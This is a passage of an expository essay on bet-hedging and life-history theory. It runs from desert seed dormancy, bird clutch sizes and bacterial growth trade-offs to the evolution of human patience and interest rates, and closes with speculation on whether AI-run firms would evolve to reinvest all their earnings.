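Many desert annuals leave part of each year's seed dormant in the soil. A dormant seed may rot or be eaten, and meanwhile it produces nothing, so in a constant environment all seeds should germinate at the first opportunity. *Delayed Germination of Seeds* reports that this holds in models with a constant environment, however long the adult plants live.

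Dan Cohen, who later worked on when annual plants should flower, explained this in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). In Cohen's model, a fixed share of the seeds germinates each year and produces a harvest that depends on the weather. The rest stay dormant, and some of them die. If g is the share that germinates, Y the number of new seeds from each germinating seed, and v the chance that a dormant seed survives the year, the seed population multiplies by

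gY + (1 − g)v

Here is what happens if good and bad years are equally likely, each germinating seed leaves ten seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 90 percent of dormant seeds survive:

| Share that germinates | Good year | Bad year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.81 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| 45% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.57 |
| 80% | 8.18 | 0.18 | 4.18 | 1.21 |
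| 100% | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The ordinary average is highest when every seed germinates, but a type that does this disappears in the first bad year. The best share to germinate is about 45 percent, slightly below the chance of a good year. If 80 percent of years were good, the best share would rise to 78 percent. Whether any seeds should stay dormant also depends on how bad the bad years are. If germinating seeds left an average of half a seed each in a bad year, all the seeds should germinate, even though the population would halve in those years.

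Ecologists tested these ideas by comparing populations of a desert annual from places that differed in dryness. Seeds from the driest places germinated under less restrictive conditions than the others, even though their seedlings fail most often, which might be expected to favor delay. But how many seeds germinate in the field also depends on how often a site meets those conditions. When the researchers accounted for both, the delays in germination matched what bet-hedging theory predicts.

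The seeds in that test also responded to water and to the time of year. Heavy rain carries information about the coming season, so sprouting only after it would be an advantage even without hedging. Indian tobacco provides clearer evidence that plants diversify. When Andrew Simons and Mark Johnston grew its seeds under controlled conditions, seeds of the same genotype germinated at different times, and some genotypes spread their germination more widely than others. Selection could therefore act on the spread itself, although Hutchings describes the result only as consistent with bet-hedging.

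Long-lived adults reduce the need for dormant seeds. *Delayed Germination of Seeds* finds that in a variable environment, adult longevity can select strongly against dormancy. An established shrub that survives a drought can make new seeds the next year, so it carries the lineage through bad years much as a seed bank does for an annual.

### Bad years for great tits

Lack's principle, which compares the average success of different clutch sizes, predicted 12 eggs for the Wytham great tits, but they laid 8.53 on average. Boyce and Perrins found that the geometric mean of success across years predicted the observed clutch size better than the other measures they tried. In years when young survived poorly, large clutches suffered much more than small ones. This made the success of birds with large clutches lower on average and more variable, and both effects favor laying fewer eggs. Boyce and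 Perrins concluded that reduced adult survival was neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the usual clutch size, and the recent meta-analysis later found that reduction to be small.

One objection is that great tits, unlike annuals, can breed again if they survive a bad year, which makes a bad year less damaging. Suppose, again treating each bird as if it bred alone, that a small clutch yields 0.8 returning young per parent in good years and 0.3 in bad ones, while a large clutch yields 1.2 and 0.1.

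| Parents that survive each year | Geometric mean, small clutch | Geometric mean, large clutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 70% | 1.22 | 1.23 |

If all parents die after breeding, the small clutch is far better. If half of them survive, its advantage almost disappears, and if 70 percent survive, the large clutch does better. A bird that survives as well as a typical tit should therefore hedge much less than an annual plant facing the same weather.

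Great tits can also adjust their clutch size to the season. The average clutch at Wytham has ranged from 7.7 eggs in one year to 12.1 in another, because the birds respond to conditions before or while they lay. If they lay fewer eggs when a poor season is coming, a calculation that assumes each female lays the same number every year overestimates the danger of large clutches.

The more basic objection is that there may be little for bad years to explain. Most of the clutches that Boyce and Perrins analyzed were natural, which probably made large ones look better than they were. Pettifor and colleagues later found that each female's best brood size was close to the number of eggs she had laid. So bad years probably account for only part of the gap between 8.53 and 12.

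### How a bacterium divides its protein

Bacteria allow more direct tests, because researchers can control their food and follow thousands of generations. A bacterium reproduces by growing and splitting in two, so full reproductive effort means putting everything into growth.

Cells grow mostly by making protein. In *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, Zhu and Dai (2024) report that protein makes up more than half of a bacterium's mass and that making it uses about 70 percent of the cell's energy. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble protein, contain protein themselves, so a cell can use its ribosomes to make more ribosomes. If a gram of ribosomal protein can assemble five grams of protein an hour, a cell with 20 percent of its protein in ribosomes grows at a rate of 1 per hour and doubles in 42 minutes. With 40 percent, it doubles in 21 minutes, about as fast as the gut bacterium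 *Escherichia coli* grows in rich broth.

A cell made only of ribosomes would have nothing to take in food or turn it into amino acids, the building blocks of protein. In *E. coli*, ribosomes and the proteins that work with them make up 10 to 40 percent of all protein, depending on how fast the cells are growing. Even in a broth full of amino acids, the cells keep some of the enzymes that make amino acids. These enzymes take up room ribosomes could use, so the cells grow more slowly than they could. But when the amino acids in the broth run out, cells with more of these enzymes start growing again sooner.

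A reserve also helps when conditions get better. Slow-growing cells keep idle ribosomes that they can activate as soon as food improves, without first building more.

### Fast growth and slow recovery

In *A universal trade-off between growth and lag in fluctuating environments*, Basan, Honda and colleagues (2020) measured what happens when a culture suddenly runs out of a preferred food such as glucose and has to live on acetate, which the cells release as waste while growing on glucose. The faster the cells had been growing before the switch, the longer they took to start growing again. *Glycolysis/gluconeogenesis specialization in microbes is driven by biochemical constraints of flux sensing* reports that *E. coli* hardly grows for about five hours after a switch from glucose to acetate.

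The delay occurs because cells break glucose down into smaller molecules, but must build small molecules up into larger ones to live on acetate. Harvard Medical School's *Universal Trade-off* explains that fast growth on glucose requires many enzymes that break molecules down. After the switch to acetate, those enzymes keep undoing the work of the few that build molecules up, so the cell cannot make the materials it needs to produce more of the enzymes it lacks.

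Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, write the shortest possible delay as

delay = β / (λ_C − λ)

Here λ is the growth rate per hour before the switch, not the yearly multiplier, λ_C is a critical rate at which the cells could never switch, and β is a constant. The delay rises more and more steeply as λ approaches λ_C. If β and λ_C were both 1, cells growing at 0.5 would need two hours to recover, cells at 0.8 would need five, and cells at 0.9 would need ten.

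Growing faster is worth a longer delay at each switch only if the food changes rarely enough. A fast strain might grow at 1.0 an hour on glucose and need five hours to switch to acetate, while a slower one grows at 0.8 and needs two. Both then grow at 0.4 on acetate. The slow strain starts growing on acetate three hours sooner, which adds 3 × 0.4, or 1.2, to the logarithm of its population size, while the fast strain gains 0.2 for each hour on glucose. The fast strain therefore does better only if the glucose lasts more than six hours. *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments* (2025) models changes that cells can only partly anticipate. In the model, populations evolve toward a stable division of protein between growth and readiness for change.

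The team found the same relationship in dozens of conditions and in other microbes, including baker's yeast. Much of this evidence compares the same cells on different foods, so by itself it does not show that inherited slowness speeds recovery. But some simple mutations in *E. coli* speed up growth in particular conditions and make the cells worse at adapting. Basan suggests that some sugars support only slow growth because they have signaled unstable conditions in the bacterium's natural surroundings. Slow growth would then be an evolved precaution rather than a result of poor food, but the experiments do not establish what those surroundings were like.

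### Fast growth and starvation

Cells that grow fast die sooner when food runs out. Biselli, Schink and Gerland (2020), in *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation*, grew *E. coli* on different foods, moved the cells to a liquid with no carbon source, and counted over the following days how many could still form colonies. Cells from rich broth died more than five times as fast as cells grown on mannose, a sugar that supports only slow growth.

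The food itself could have caused the difference, so the researchers also grew cells on a single food, glycerol, and controlled how quickly the cells received it. Once starved, cells that had grown at 0.3 an hour died at 0.25 a day. A mutant that had grown at 0.9 an hour, also on glycerol, died at 0.59 a day. After ten days, these rates would leave about 8 percent of the slow-growing cells alive and 0.3 percent of the fast-growing ones.

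Starving cells live on what leaks out of dead ones. Cells that grew faster before starving are larger, so their remains feed more survivors. It takes about eight dead cells to support one new cell after the slowest growth, and about four after the fastest. But the amount each living cell needs to stay alive rises about fivefold over the same range, which more than cancels the benefit.

Biselli and colleagues used the measured death rates to calculate the best growth rate for a bacterium that alternates between feast and famine. Over one cycle, the logarithm of its numbers rises by the growth rate times the length of the feast, and falls by the death rate times the length of the famine. For a feast of three hours, their formula gives:

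| Length of famine | Best growth rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 2.25 |
| 3 days | 1.56 |
| 6 days | 0.86 |

*E. coli* can reach a growth rate of about 2.2 per hour in rich broth, so after short famines it should grow as fast as it can. With three-day famines, a type that grows at 1.56 per hour multiplies 5.4-fold per cycle, while one that grows at 2.2 multiplies only 2.5-fold. Fast growth loses because the cells cannot change their protein quickly enough when the food stops. Uncertainty is not the cause, since these famines come on a regular schedule.

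The experiment probably exaggerates this problem, because the researchers removed all the food at once. Biselli and colleagues calculate that when several foods run out one after another, growth slows in steps and cells have time to prepare. They also removed the gene for a protein that controls much of *E. coli*'s response to stress. Slower growth still led to slower death, but the effect was weaker, so the stress response explains only part of it.

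Zhu and Dai describe a genetic test in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. When researchers disabled a gene that directs protein toward survival, the cells grew faster but survived starvation less well. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the comparison between foods, because the two strains received the same resources but used them differently.

Slow growers are also common outside the laboratory. SAR11 and *Prochlorococcus*, which take days to double, make up nearly half of the drifting cells in the ocean. Their abundance shows that fast growth is often not the most successful trait, but it doesn't establish the reason. They may succeed more by using scarce food efficiently than by surviving famines.

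### A dormant minority

A bacterial population can also hedge by diversifying. In many *E. coli* populations, a few cells barely grow or do not grow at all, although they have the same genes as the rest. Antibiotics mostly kill growing cells, so these "persisters" often survive treatment and later restart the population (George, Wingreen and Reddy, 2025, *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*).

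If one cell in a thousand is a dormant persister, the population grows only about 0.1 percent more slowly. Suppose an antibiotic then kills all but one in a million of the growing cells and none of the dormant ones. The type with persisters ends up with about a thousand times as many survivors as a type without them. The second type would need around 10,000 doublings in undisturbed conditions to make up the difference. *Wide lag time distributions break a trade-off between reproduction* reports a similar result for cells that wake up late after starvation. These cells can survive antibiotics that arrive before they wake, and they hardly delay the population's return to growth, because the cells that wake early multiply so quickly.

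Other dormant cells had been growing the fastest. When researchers move yeast from glucose to another sugar, maltose, some cells resume growth within hours. Others, which had been growing faster on glucose, stop for the full day of the experiment and start again only if glucose returns. *Phenotypic bistability in Escherichia coli's central carbon metabolism* describes the same pattern in *E. coli*, where only cells that had not grown very fast on glucose could switch to another carbon source once the glucose ran out.

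George and colleagues calculated when such a mixture would be the best strategy. The best strategy never included more than two kinds of cell. A single kind did best when the environment spent most of its time in one state. A mixture did best under intermediate conditions, and it always combined cells that recovered quickly with cells that never switched. The model also predicted how the share of quick-switching cells should vary with the length of their delay, and existing data on yeast fit the prediction. Differences between cells can also arise by accident, so this fit is evidence that selection has shaped them.

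### Eighty thousand generations of steady feeding

Organisms have much less reason to hold back if food arrives on a dependable schedule. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) with 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks containing a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population to fresh food, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. The populations had passed 82,000 generations by late 2025, according to *Return of the coli* (2025) on the LTEE website.

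In the competitions, fitness is the ratio of the two types' growth rates while they share a flask. A fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved cells double three times while the ancestors double twice. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution*, give a formula that fits the first 50,000 generations and puts no upper limit on fitness:

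| Generations | Fitness compared with the ancestor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.72 |

The last figure is a prediction, which the team tested by running more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. (They couldn't use the other three because one had evolved to feed on citrate, another chemical in the flasks, and two no longer formed colonies that researchers could count reliably.) Fitness rose in all nine between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by 5.1 percent on average. The formula had predicted 3.9 percent, and a rival formula with an upper limit only 1.3 percent.

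Selection has therefore kept favoring faster multiplication for tens of thousands of generations. This contradicts any claim that evolution always favors restraint, but it fits the calculations above, because the cells starve for less than a day at a time. If the glucose lasts eight hours, Biselli's formula gives a best growth rate of 4 per hour, far above anything *E. coli* can reach. Throwing away 99 percent of the cells every day does not favor caution either, because fast and slow cells have the same chance of ending up in the next flask.

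Part of the improvement came from starting to grow sooner after each transfer. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the ancestor took about an hour to start, while its descendants start at once. Because the transfers come at regular times, a cell can prepare for the next one.

*The stagnation paradox* points out that when the evolved bacteria grow alone in the standard conditions, they produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor did. Their higher fitness is an advantage over rivals in the same flask, so it does not mean that an evolved population grown alone produces more cells from the same glucose.

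The trade-off between growth and recovery persisted even under steady feeding. In one population, two types have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. One grows about 20 percent faster on glucose and releases more acetate. The other grows more slowly but switches to the acetate sooner once the glucose runs out. As the fast type becomes more common, it leaves more acetate for the slow one, so neither can eliminate the other.

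Mukherjee and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the food. When they added plenty of acetate every day, the slow-growing type no longer depended on its rival's waste and displaced that rival. When they replaced glucose with glycerol, on which neither type releases acetate, only one type survived. A mutant that grew fast on glucose and also switched quickly to acetate should have displaced both types, but none had done so in all those generations.

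## Does selection favour unlimited saving?

A bacterium that keeps enzymes it does not yet need gives up some growth now so that it can recover faster later. People make a similar exchange when they save. Since about 1990, several economists and anthropologists have used life-history theory to work out how patient evolved creatures should be. They measure patience by the discount rate, the yearly increase that just makes up for waiting. Someone with a discount rate of 3 percent would be equally happy with 100 apples now or about 103 next year.

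### Patience within one lifetime

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, start with a parent that can have a child now or later. A later birth is worth less because the parent may die first and because, in a growing population, one more child will be a smaller share of the total. The Euler-Lotka equation already includes both discounts.

If 2 percent of parents die each year and the population grows by 1 percent, a birth next year is worth about 0.97 (0.98/1.01) of a birth now. The evolved discount rate is therefore about 3 percent, the sum of mortality and population growth. A parent that delayed a birth by 20 years would need about 1.8 births to make up for it.

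As with parental effort, a higher death rate at every age does not by itself change how much saving selection favours. If deaths rise from 2 to 3 percent a year, population growth falls from 1 percent to zero, so the two rates still add up to 3 percent.

Real people seem much less patient than this. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates from hunter-gatherers that put yearly mortality between 1 percent for ten-year-olds and 4 percent for sixty-year-olds, and human population growth must have averaged almost zero over the past two million years. The calculation therefore predicts discount rates of 1 to 4 percent, but estimates for modern people run as high as 12 to 20 percent. (Those estimates concern money, not births, so the two need not match exactly.)

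Disasters that strike the whole population could explain part of the gap. Suppose that in ordinary years 2 percent of people die and the population grows by 3 percent, but once a century an epidemic kills 95 percent of people of every age. Over the long run, population growth is zero and mortality averages about 3 percent a year, so adding growth and mortality gives a discount rate of 3 percent. But the epidemic does not affect the choice between early and late births, because it kills the same share of children already born as of parents who have waited. Selection therefore favors a discount rate of 5 percent, the sum of mortality and population growth in ordinary years.

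If the same deaths occurred independently, the population would grow by about 2 percent a year, and growth and mortality would again add up to 5 percent. When people face the risk together, long-run growth is lower, just as variation lowers geometric mean growth, but the disadvantage of waiting is no smaller.

This version of the model can hardly account for discount rates of 12 to 20 percent. Human populations rarely grow by more than about 4 percent a year even in good times, so with ordinary mortality the model gives a discount rate of at most 6 to 8 percent. Robson and Samuelson also show that the discount rate can vary with age if shared dangers affect some ages more than others.

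### Saving for the next generation

People also save for their descendants. In 1990 the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart asked how much of this people would do under natural selection. According to Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, they concluded that selection would favor the golden rule of saving, the rate that gives each generation the highest living standard that later generations can also maintain.

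The golden-rule saving rate is well below 100 percent. Suppose each person's output is the square root of the capital he or she works with (tools, buildings and cleared land). To keep capital per person steady, people must add 5 percent to it each year: 4 percent to replace what wears out and 1 percent to equip a growing population.

| Share of output saved | Capital per person | Output per person | Left to live on |
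|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 256 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 400 | 20 | 0 |

A family that saved everything would have the most capital but nothing to eat. Hansson and Stuart assumed that a lineage multiplies faster when its members have more to live on, so in this example selection favours the lineage that saves half its output. At that saving rate, one more unit of capital produces 0.05 a year, of which 0.04 replaces wear. The remaining return of 1 percent equals the population's growth rate. A family that chooses to save no more than this must have a discount rate of 1 percent between generations, so the evolved discount rate equals the population's growth rate.

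Hansson and Stuart estimated this rate at between zero and a few percent a year, based on population growth in several European countries since 1500. Collins points out that the upper figure assumes patience can evolve within a few centuries. Saving rates also do not fit the prediction well. People in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, though rates in some Asian countries are closer to it.

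### Two percent a year

In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers took account of sexual reproduction in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, which compares three rates of exchange between present and future benefits. At the biological rate, trading a present benefit for a later one leaves the spread of a person's genes unchanged. At the personal rate, the person is equally happy with either benefit. The market rate is what lenders receive.

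If the biological and personal rates differed, a mutation that changed people's preferences could spread, so evolution should bring these rates together. If the personal rate and the market interest rate differed, people could gain by lending or borrowing more, and would do so until the rates matched. The market interest rate should therefore equal the biological rate.

To calculate the biological rate, Rogers considers a mother who gives something up so that her daughter will benefit one generation later, when the daughter is as old as the mother is now. At the same age, both have the same reproductive value. In a steady economy they also have the same wealth, so a given benefit helps each of them equally. But the daughter has only an even chance of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's. A gene that makes mothers save for their daughters therefore breaks even only if the daughter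 receives twice what her mother gave up. Savings must double in a generation, which gives

interest rate = (ln 2)/T + population growth

Here T is the average age at which mothers give birth. In Taiwan in 1906 it was 28.9 years, so without population growth the formula gives 2.4 percent a year. Rogers rounds this to about 2 percent and considers it close to actual long-term interest rates after inflation.

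The ln 2 comes entirely from the assumption that parent and child share half their genes. Hansson and Stuart had treated children as genetic copies of their parents. If they were, the daughter would need to receive only as much as her mother gave up, apart from an allowance for population growth, and the first term would be ln 1, which is zero.

Rogers also used birth and death records to study savers who do not know which relative will benefit. A 20-year-old woman should discount a five-year delay at almost 6 percent a year, because her reproductive value is about to decline. For a 20-year delay, her average rate is 3.2 percent, so she should value a benefit at age 40 about half as much as the same benefit now. For delays of more than 50 years, the rate is about 2 percent at any age.

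*The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) describes a basic problem with Rogers's argument that Robson and Szentes had raised in 2008. A 25-year-old who saves for her newborn's twenty-fifth birthday needs her savings to double in 25 years, which takes a return of 2.8 percent a year. A 30-year-old who saves for her newborn's thirtieth birthday needs only 2.3 percent. Rogers's method requires one interest rate that leaves both women indifferent to saving a little more, and no rate can do that. Rogers also used a measure of reproductive value that treats all newborns as alike, although help from parents makes some more likely to survive than others.

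In the 2012 model, parents divide resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Since a child has only an even chance of inheriting any given gene from a parent, parents that reproduce sexually keep more for themselves than asexual parents do. They therefore live longer, which gives them more reason to wait. Sharing only half their genes with a child can thus make parents more patient, whereas in Rogers's model it made them less patient. The match between ln 2 per generation and modern interest rates is therefore weak evidence that kinship sets the rate.

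Robson and colleagues also offer a reason why young adults often seem more impatient than their low mortality would predict, and older people more patient than their high mortality would predict. Young adults can expect to produce more later, when they will be able to give their children more and each extra gift will help less. A gift now is therefore worth more to them than the same gift later. Older people's output is falling, so a later gift is worth more to them than the same gift now.

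### Counting wealth instead of descendants

All these models measure success by descendants, who have to eat, so a lineage that saved everything would die out. An investment fund does not have this constraint. Suppose two funds earn the same return, but one spends 1 percent of its wealth a year on consumption (spending that brings no later return in growth or survival) and the other spends 2 percent. If both spend steadily through the year, the first fund's wealth relative to the second's grows by a factor of e^(0.01t) in t years.

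If the two funds start equal, the thriftier one is about 2.7 times as rich after 100 years and 148 times as rich after 500, so the other's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 27 percent and then to 0.7 percent. With a 5 percent return, the other fund still grows 20-fold in the first century. A third fund that spent nothing would outgrow both. Selection by wealth therefore sets no limit on saving in this example, unlike selection by descendants.

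Investors also differ in the returns they earn. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) summarize their 1992 proof about which investment rules win in that case. In their model, each investor saves a share of their wealth and divides the savings among assets that each pay out in one possible state of the world. The investor whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate eventually owns everything. An investor can achieve this by saving at least as large a share as anyone else and dividing the savings according to the true odds.

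For example, suppose that each round has a 60 percent chance of rain and otherwise brings drought. An accurate investor puts 60 percent of savings into the asset that pays out in rain, while an overconfident one puts in 80 percent. If both save the same share of their wealth, the accurate investor gains on the other by about 11 percent a round. But if the accurate investor saves 80 percent of wealth each round and the overconfident one saves 90 percent, the extra saving more than makes up for the mistaken beliefs, and the overconfident investor pulls ahead by about 1.3 percent a round.

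The 1992 proof took saving rules as given. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied investors who choose how much to save according to their own patience. They proved that, under certain market conditions, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who survives. If two investors have equally accurate beliefs, the less patient one's consumption falls toward zero, whatever their attitudes to risk, because that investor keeps promising future goods in exchange for goods now.

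The two funds are a special case of this result. Investors with logarithmic preferences, a standard assumption, spend a share of their wealth each year roughly equal to their discount rate. The wealth of two such investors with discount rates of 1 and 2 percent would therefore diverge at the same rate as the funds.

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, list the conditions: investors live forever and never change their discount rates, the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits, and markets are complete. In a complete market, investors can buy or sell a claim on goods in every possible future. Real markets are far from complete, and real fortunes pass to heirs who may be less thrifty than the founder. Blume and Easley warn that their models are "distinctly not biological", since they contain nothing like genetic inheritance.

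The result can fail when markets are incomplete. If overly optimistic investors push up asset prices, investors with accurate beliefs may sensibly consume more now and save less, and can then lose all their wealth to the optimists. Coury and Sciubba found that in incomplete markets, some investors with mistaken beliefs can survive whatever the discount rates.

Even in complete markets, the most patient investor wins without saving without limit, and eventually consumes nearly all the goods the economy supplies. Selection also acts only on the investors who are present, and they may all be impatient. The economist Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that the prize goes to the relatively fastest, "even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey).

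Saving can affect survival as well as growth. In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner modeled firms that face random losses and choose how much of their earnings to pay to their owners. A firm that maximizes the expected value of these payments, counting later ones for less, keeps its reserves below a ceiling, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it, and such a run is certain to come eventually. Firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

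Patience can also be a disadvantage when others can exploit it. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) models farmers who invest in a crop and sheriffs who demand part of it under threat of later punishment. Patient farmers grow more but fear the punishment more, so sheriffs demand more from them.

With one set of model values, a farmer who values the next period at 64 percent of the present one harvests 20 percent less than a fully patient farmer but hands over 49 percent less to the sheriffs. A stable population can then include impatient farmers, while the sheriffs evolve to be more patient. This result depends on sheriffs being able to tell how patient each farmer is, so it shows only that selection need not always favor patience.

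### Have people become more patient?

Inflation-adjusted interest rates have fallen from about 11 or 12 percent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 percent today. The return on English land fell from around 10 percent in the thirteenth century to 1 or 2 percent. These declines are hard to reconcile with Rogers's prediction that the interest rate would stay near 2 percent because kinship does not change. Stefanski and Trew (2024) conclude in *Selection, patience, and the interest rate* that natural selection for patience is the key to explaining the decline.

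They argue that people differ in patience, that children tend to resemble their parents in this respect, and that patient people have more children. The share of patient people should therefore rise, and as more people are willing to save, lenders should accept lower interest rates. Stefanski and Trew's 2023 working paper models this with parents who treat children partly as an investment in the future. In the model, patient families have more children and accumulate more capital, so selection by descendants and selection by wealth both favour patience.

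The model starts in 1300 and runs for 28 generations of 25 years. Its figures imply that the average person in 1300 valued a benefit one generation away at about 4 percent of the same benefit now, compared with 21 percent in 2000. To isolate the effect of selection, Stefanski and Trew compared this model with one in which everyone is equally patient. Selection accounted for roughly all of the fall in interest rates when they measured it from 1325 to 2000, and for 53 to 69 percent when they used the long-term trend or the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

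Some other explanations for the fall in interest rates fit the timing poorly. Faster economic growth after 1800 should have raised rates, and life expectancy began to rise only in the nineteenth century, when rates had already been falling for hundreds of years. Stefanski and Trew also concluded that changes in risk could not explain the fall. The model agrees with some evidence that they did not use to build it. Investment in Britain rose over the centuries, and English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer fathers had more surviving children.

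The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of how patient people were in 1300. Nobody measured patience then, so Stefanski and Trew inferred it by running the model backward from modern surveys, experiments and investment returns. If selection was weaker than in the model, people in 1300 were more patient than estimated, and something else must have kept interest rates high.

The strength of selection depends on how many more children patient people have. The model's figures imply that a family one standard deviation more patient than average in 2000 would leave about 14 percent more descendants per generation. The direct evidence for this link comes from a few modern studies, including one of families in Bangladesh and one of women in Indian villages. Stefanski and Trew's earlier draft adds a German survey in which people rated their own patience from 0 to 10. Those with higher ratings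 had more children, even after the researchers allowed for age, income and other differences. But raising children might also make people more patient, and a modern correlation is weak evidence about medieval families.

The main model also assumes that children inherit their parents' patience exactly. If children inherited only half of their parents' difference from the average, the same difference in family size would change average patience about half as fast. Stefanski and Trew tested a version in which some children are slightly more or less patient than their parents. This sped up selection, because the more patient children had larger families. They did not calculate what would happen if children tended to be closer to the average than their parents, though they argue that this tendency would have to be very strong to cancel the effect.

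The model also cannot show how patient people would eventually become, because its equations work only if patience stays below a certain limit. Based on the researchers' figures, that limit corresponds to a discount rate of about 2.2 percent a year.

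## Must AI-run firms evolve to reinvest everything?

When success is measured by wealth instead of descendants, selection can favor saving without limit. But most firms have owners, managers and workers who want to spend part of what the firm earns. A firm in which AI systems make the decisions and do the work might face much less pressure to spend. If such firms competed for long enough, the ones that reinvested all their earnings might end up owning nearly everything.

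### Who would own an automated economy?

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make the fullest case for this in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Today, machines need people to run them. When rich people save more and build more machines, each machine becomes less useful, so interest rates fall and wages rise, which limits how far savers can pull ahead. Once machines can do all the work, this limit disappears, and anyone who keeps saving a larger share of income than others will get ever further ahead.

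Trammell and Patel conclude that almost all wealth will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, commit themselves and their heirs to go on saving, and invest by something close to the Kelly rule. This rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which amounts to maximizing its geometric mean growth. They therefore don't recommend growing as fast as possible at any risk. Their advice to people at the top is to save almost everything while taking care not to go bust. (Those far behind should gamble, in their view, because nothing else gives them any hope of catching up.)

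The argument assumes that governments redistribute little, and that wars and spendthrift heirs don't break up fortunes. Trammell and Patel point out that a legal minimum on spending would stop the biggest savers from outgrowing everyone else. They make no claim about when full automation will arrive. Their prediction is more about owners than firms. If a firm pays out all its profits and its owners invest the money in other firms, the owners have still saved everything.

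*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) suggests how quickly savers could outgrow others. It uses data on purchases among 398 sectors of the US economy to calculate how fast an automated economy could reproduce its own factories and machines. With today's production methods, an economy that reinvested all its output could double in about 1.2 years, even after allowing for construction delays, costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels. If people consumed as much as a standard model of saving suggests, doubling would take about 2.2 years.

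The author also compares two countries that could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have more than twice the output of the second after two years (e^1.6 against e^0.8). The doubling time of 1.2 years allows for some factory downtime. If every machine ran every hour of the week, an economy that reinvested everything could double in about nine months, the fastest that today's production methods would allow. Even this calculation does not put everything into expansion, because some of the reinvested output replaces worn-out machines.

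### A race between the stars

The most explicitly evolutionary version of the argument is about space travel. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) imagined colonists who spread from star to star. Each colony grows and then launches "seeds" that start new colonies, and an unoccupied star belongs to whoever arrives first. Slower colonists fall behind, so eventually the leading edge contains only those who advance at the highest speed they can sustain.

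Sustaining that speed takes some patience. Suppose that seeds travel at half the speed of light and that accidents destroy half of them every five light-years. If a colony launches 100 seeds, it can expect one to survive a journey of about 33 light-years. With invented figures for how fast a colony grows, its speed of advance depends on how long it waits:

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Light-years traveled | Years in flight | Light-years advanced per year |
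|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 100 | 33 | 66 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 58 | 116 | 0.18 |

Hanson proved that if the danger per light-year is constant, colonists at the leading edge should not launch seeds until their colony's growth has begun to slow. A colony that launches as soon as it can has too few seeds to send them far, and one that waits 200 years gains little from the later years.

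Hanson also worked out how a colony should divide its resources over time. If its capital grows by 10 percent a year and a year's delay makes each seed worth 2 percent less, it should put everything into growth. Once growth falls to 2 percent, it should spend all its capital on seeds at once. Cohen found the same all-or-nothing switch for annual plants. The winning colonies therefore do not reproduce as early as possible, even in a race where only speed matters.

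But they do give up luxuries. A decade later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described life at the leading edge as about as hard as that of most wild animals, with little left over for anything that does not speed up growth or travel. Colonists there accept that most of their seeds will fail, because these losses average out, but they may be more cautious about dangers that threaten a whole region.

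These conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that technology has stopped improving and is available to everyone, that no government can control the frontier, that colonists pass on their strategies, and that conquering a settled star takes more resources than it yields. Hanson estimated at least a 5 percent chance that this picture will fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. Firms on Earth meet few of these conditions. They operate under shared laws, they can buy or imitate one another, and new technology often lets latecomers overtake established firms.

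### What counts as reinvestment

To apply life-history theory to firms, we need to decide which kinds of spending correspond to growth, repair and offspring:

| In an organism | In an AI-run firm |
|---|---|
| Growth | More servers, robots and factories |
| Offspring | New copies of the software, with hardware to run them, or new firms |
| Repair and immunity | Maintenance, testing and security |
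| Body fat, dormant seeds | Cash, spare capacity and backups |

All of this spending is reinvestment in the broad sense, because it raises a firm's later wealth or its chance of survival. Consumption is the spending that does neither, such as an owner's yacht, or a gift that never brings the firm customers, goodwill or legal protection. A bird that raises six chicks instead of seven is likewise reinvesting the food it saves, because it uses that food to stay alive and breed again.

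Suppose three firms each earn 20 percent a year on their capital and have a one in ten chance each year of a serious cyberattack. The first puts all its earnings into new capacity. The second spends 3 of the 20 percentage points on security and backups. The third spends the same on security and backups, and its owners spend another 2 points on luxuries.

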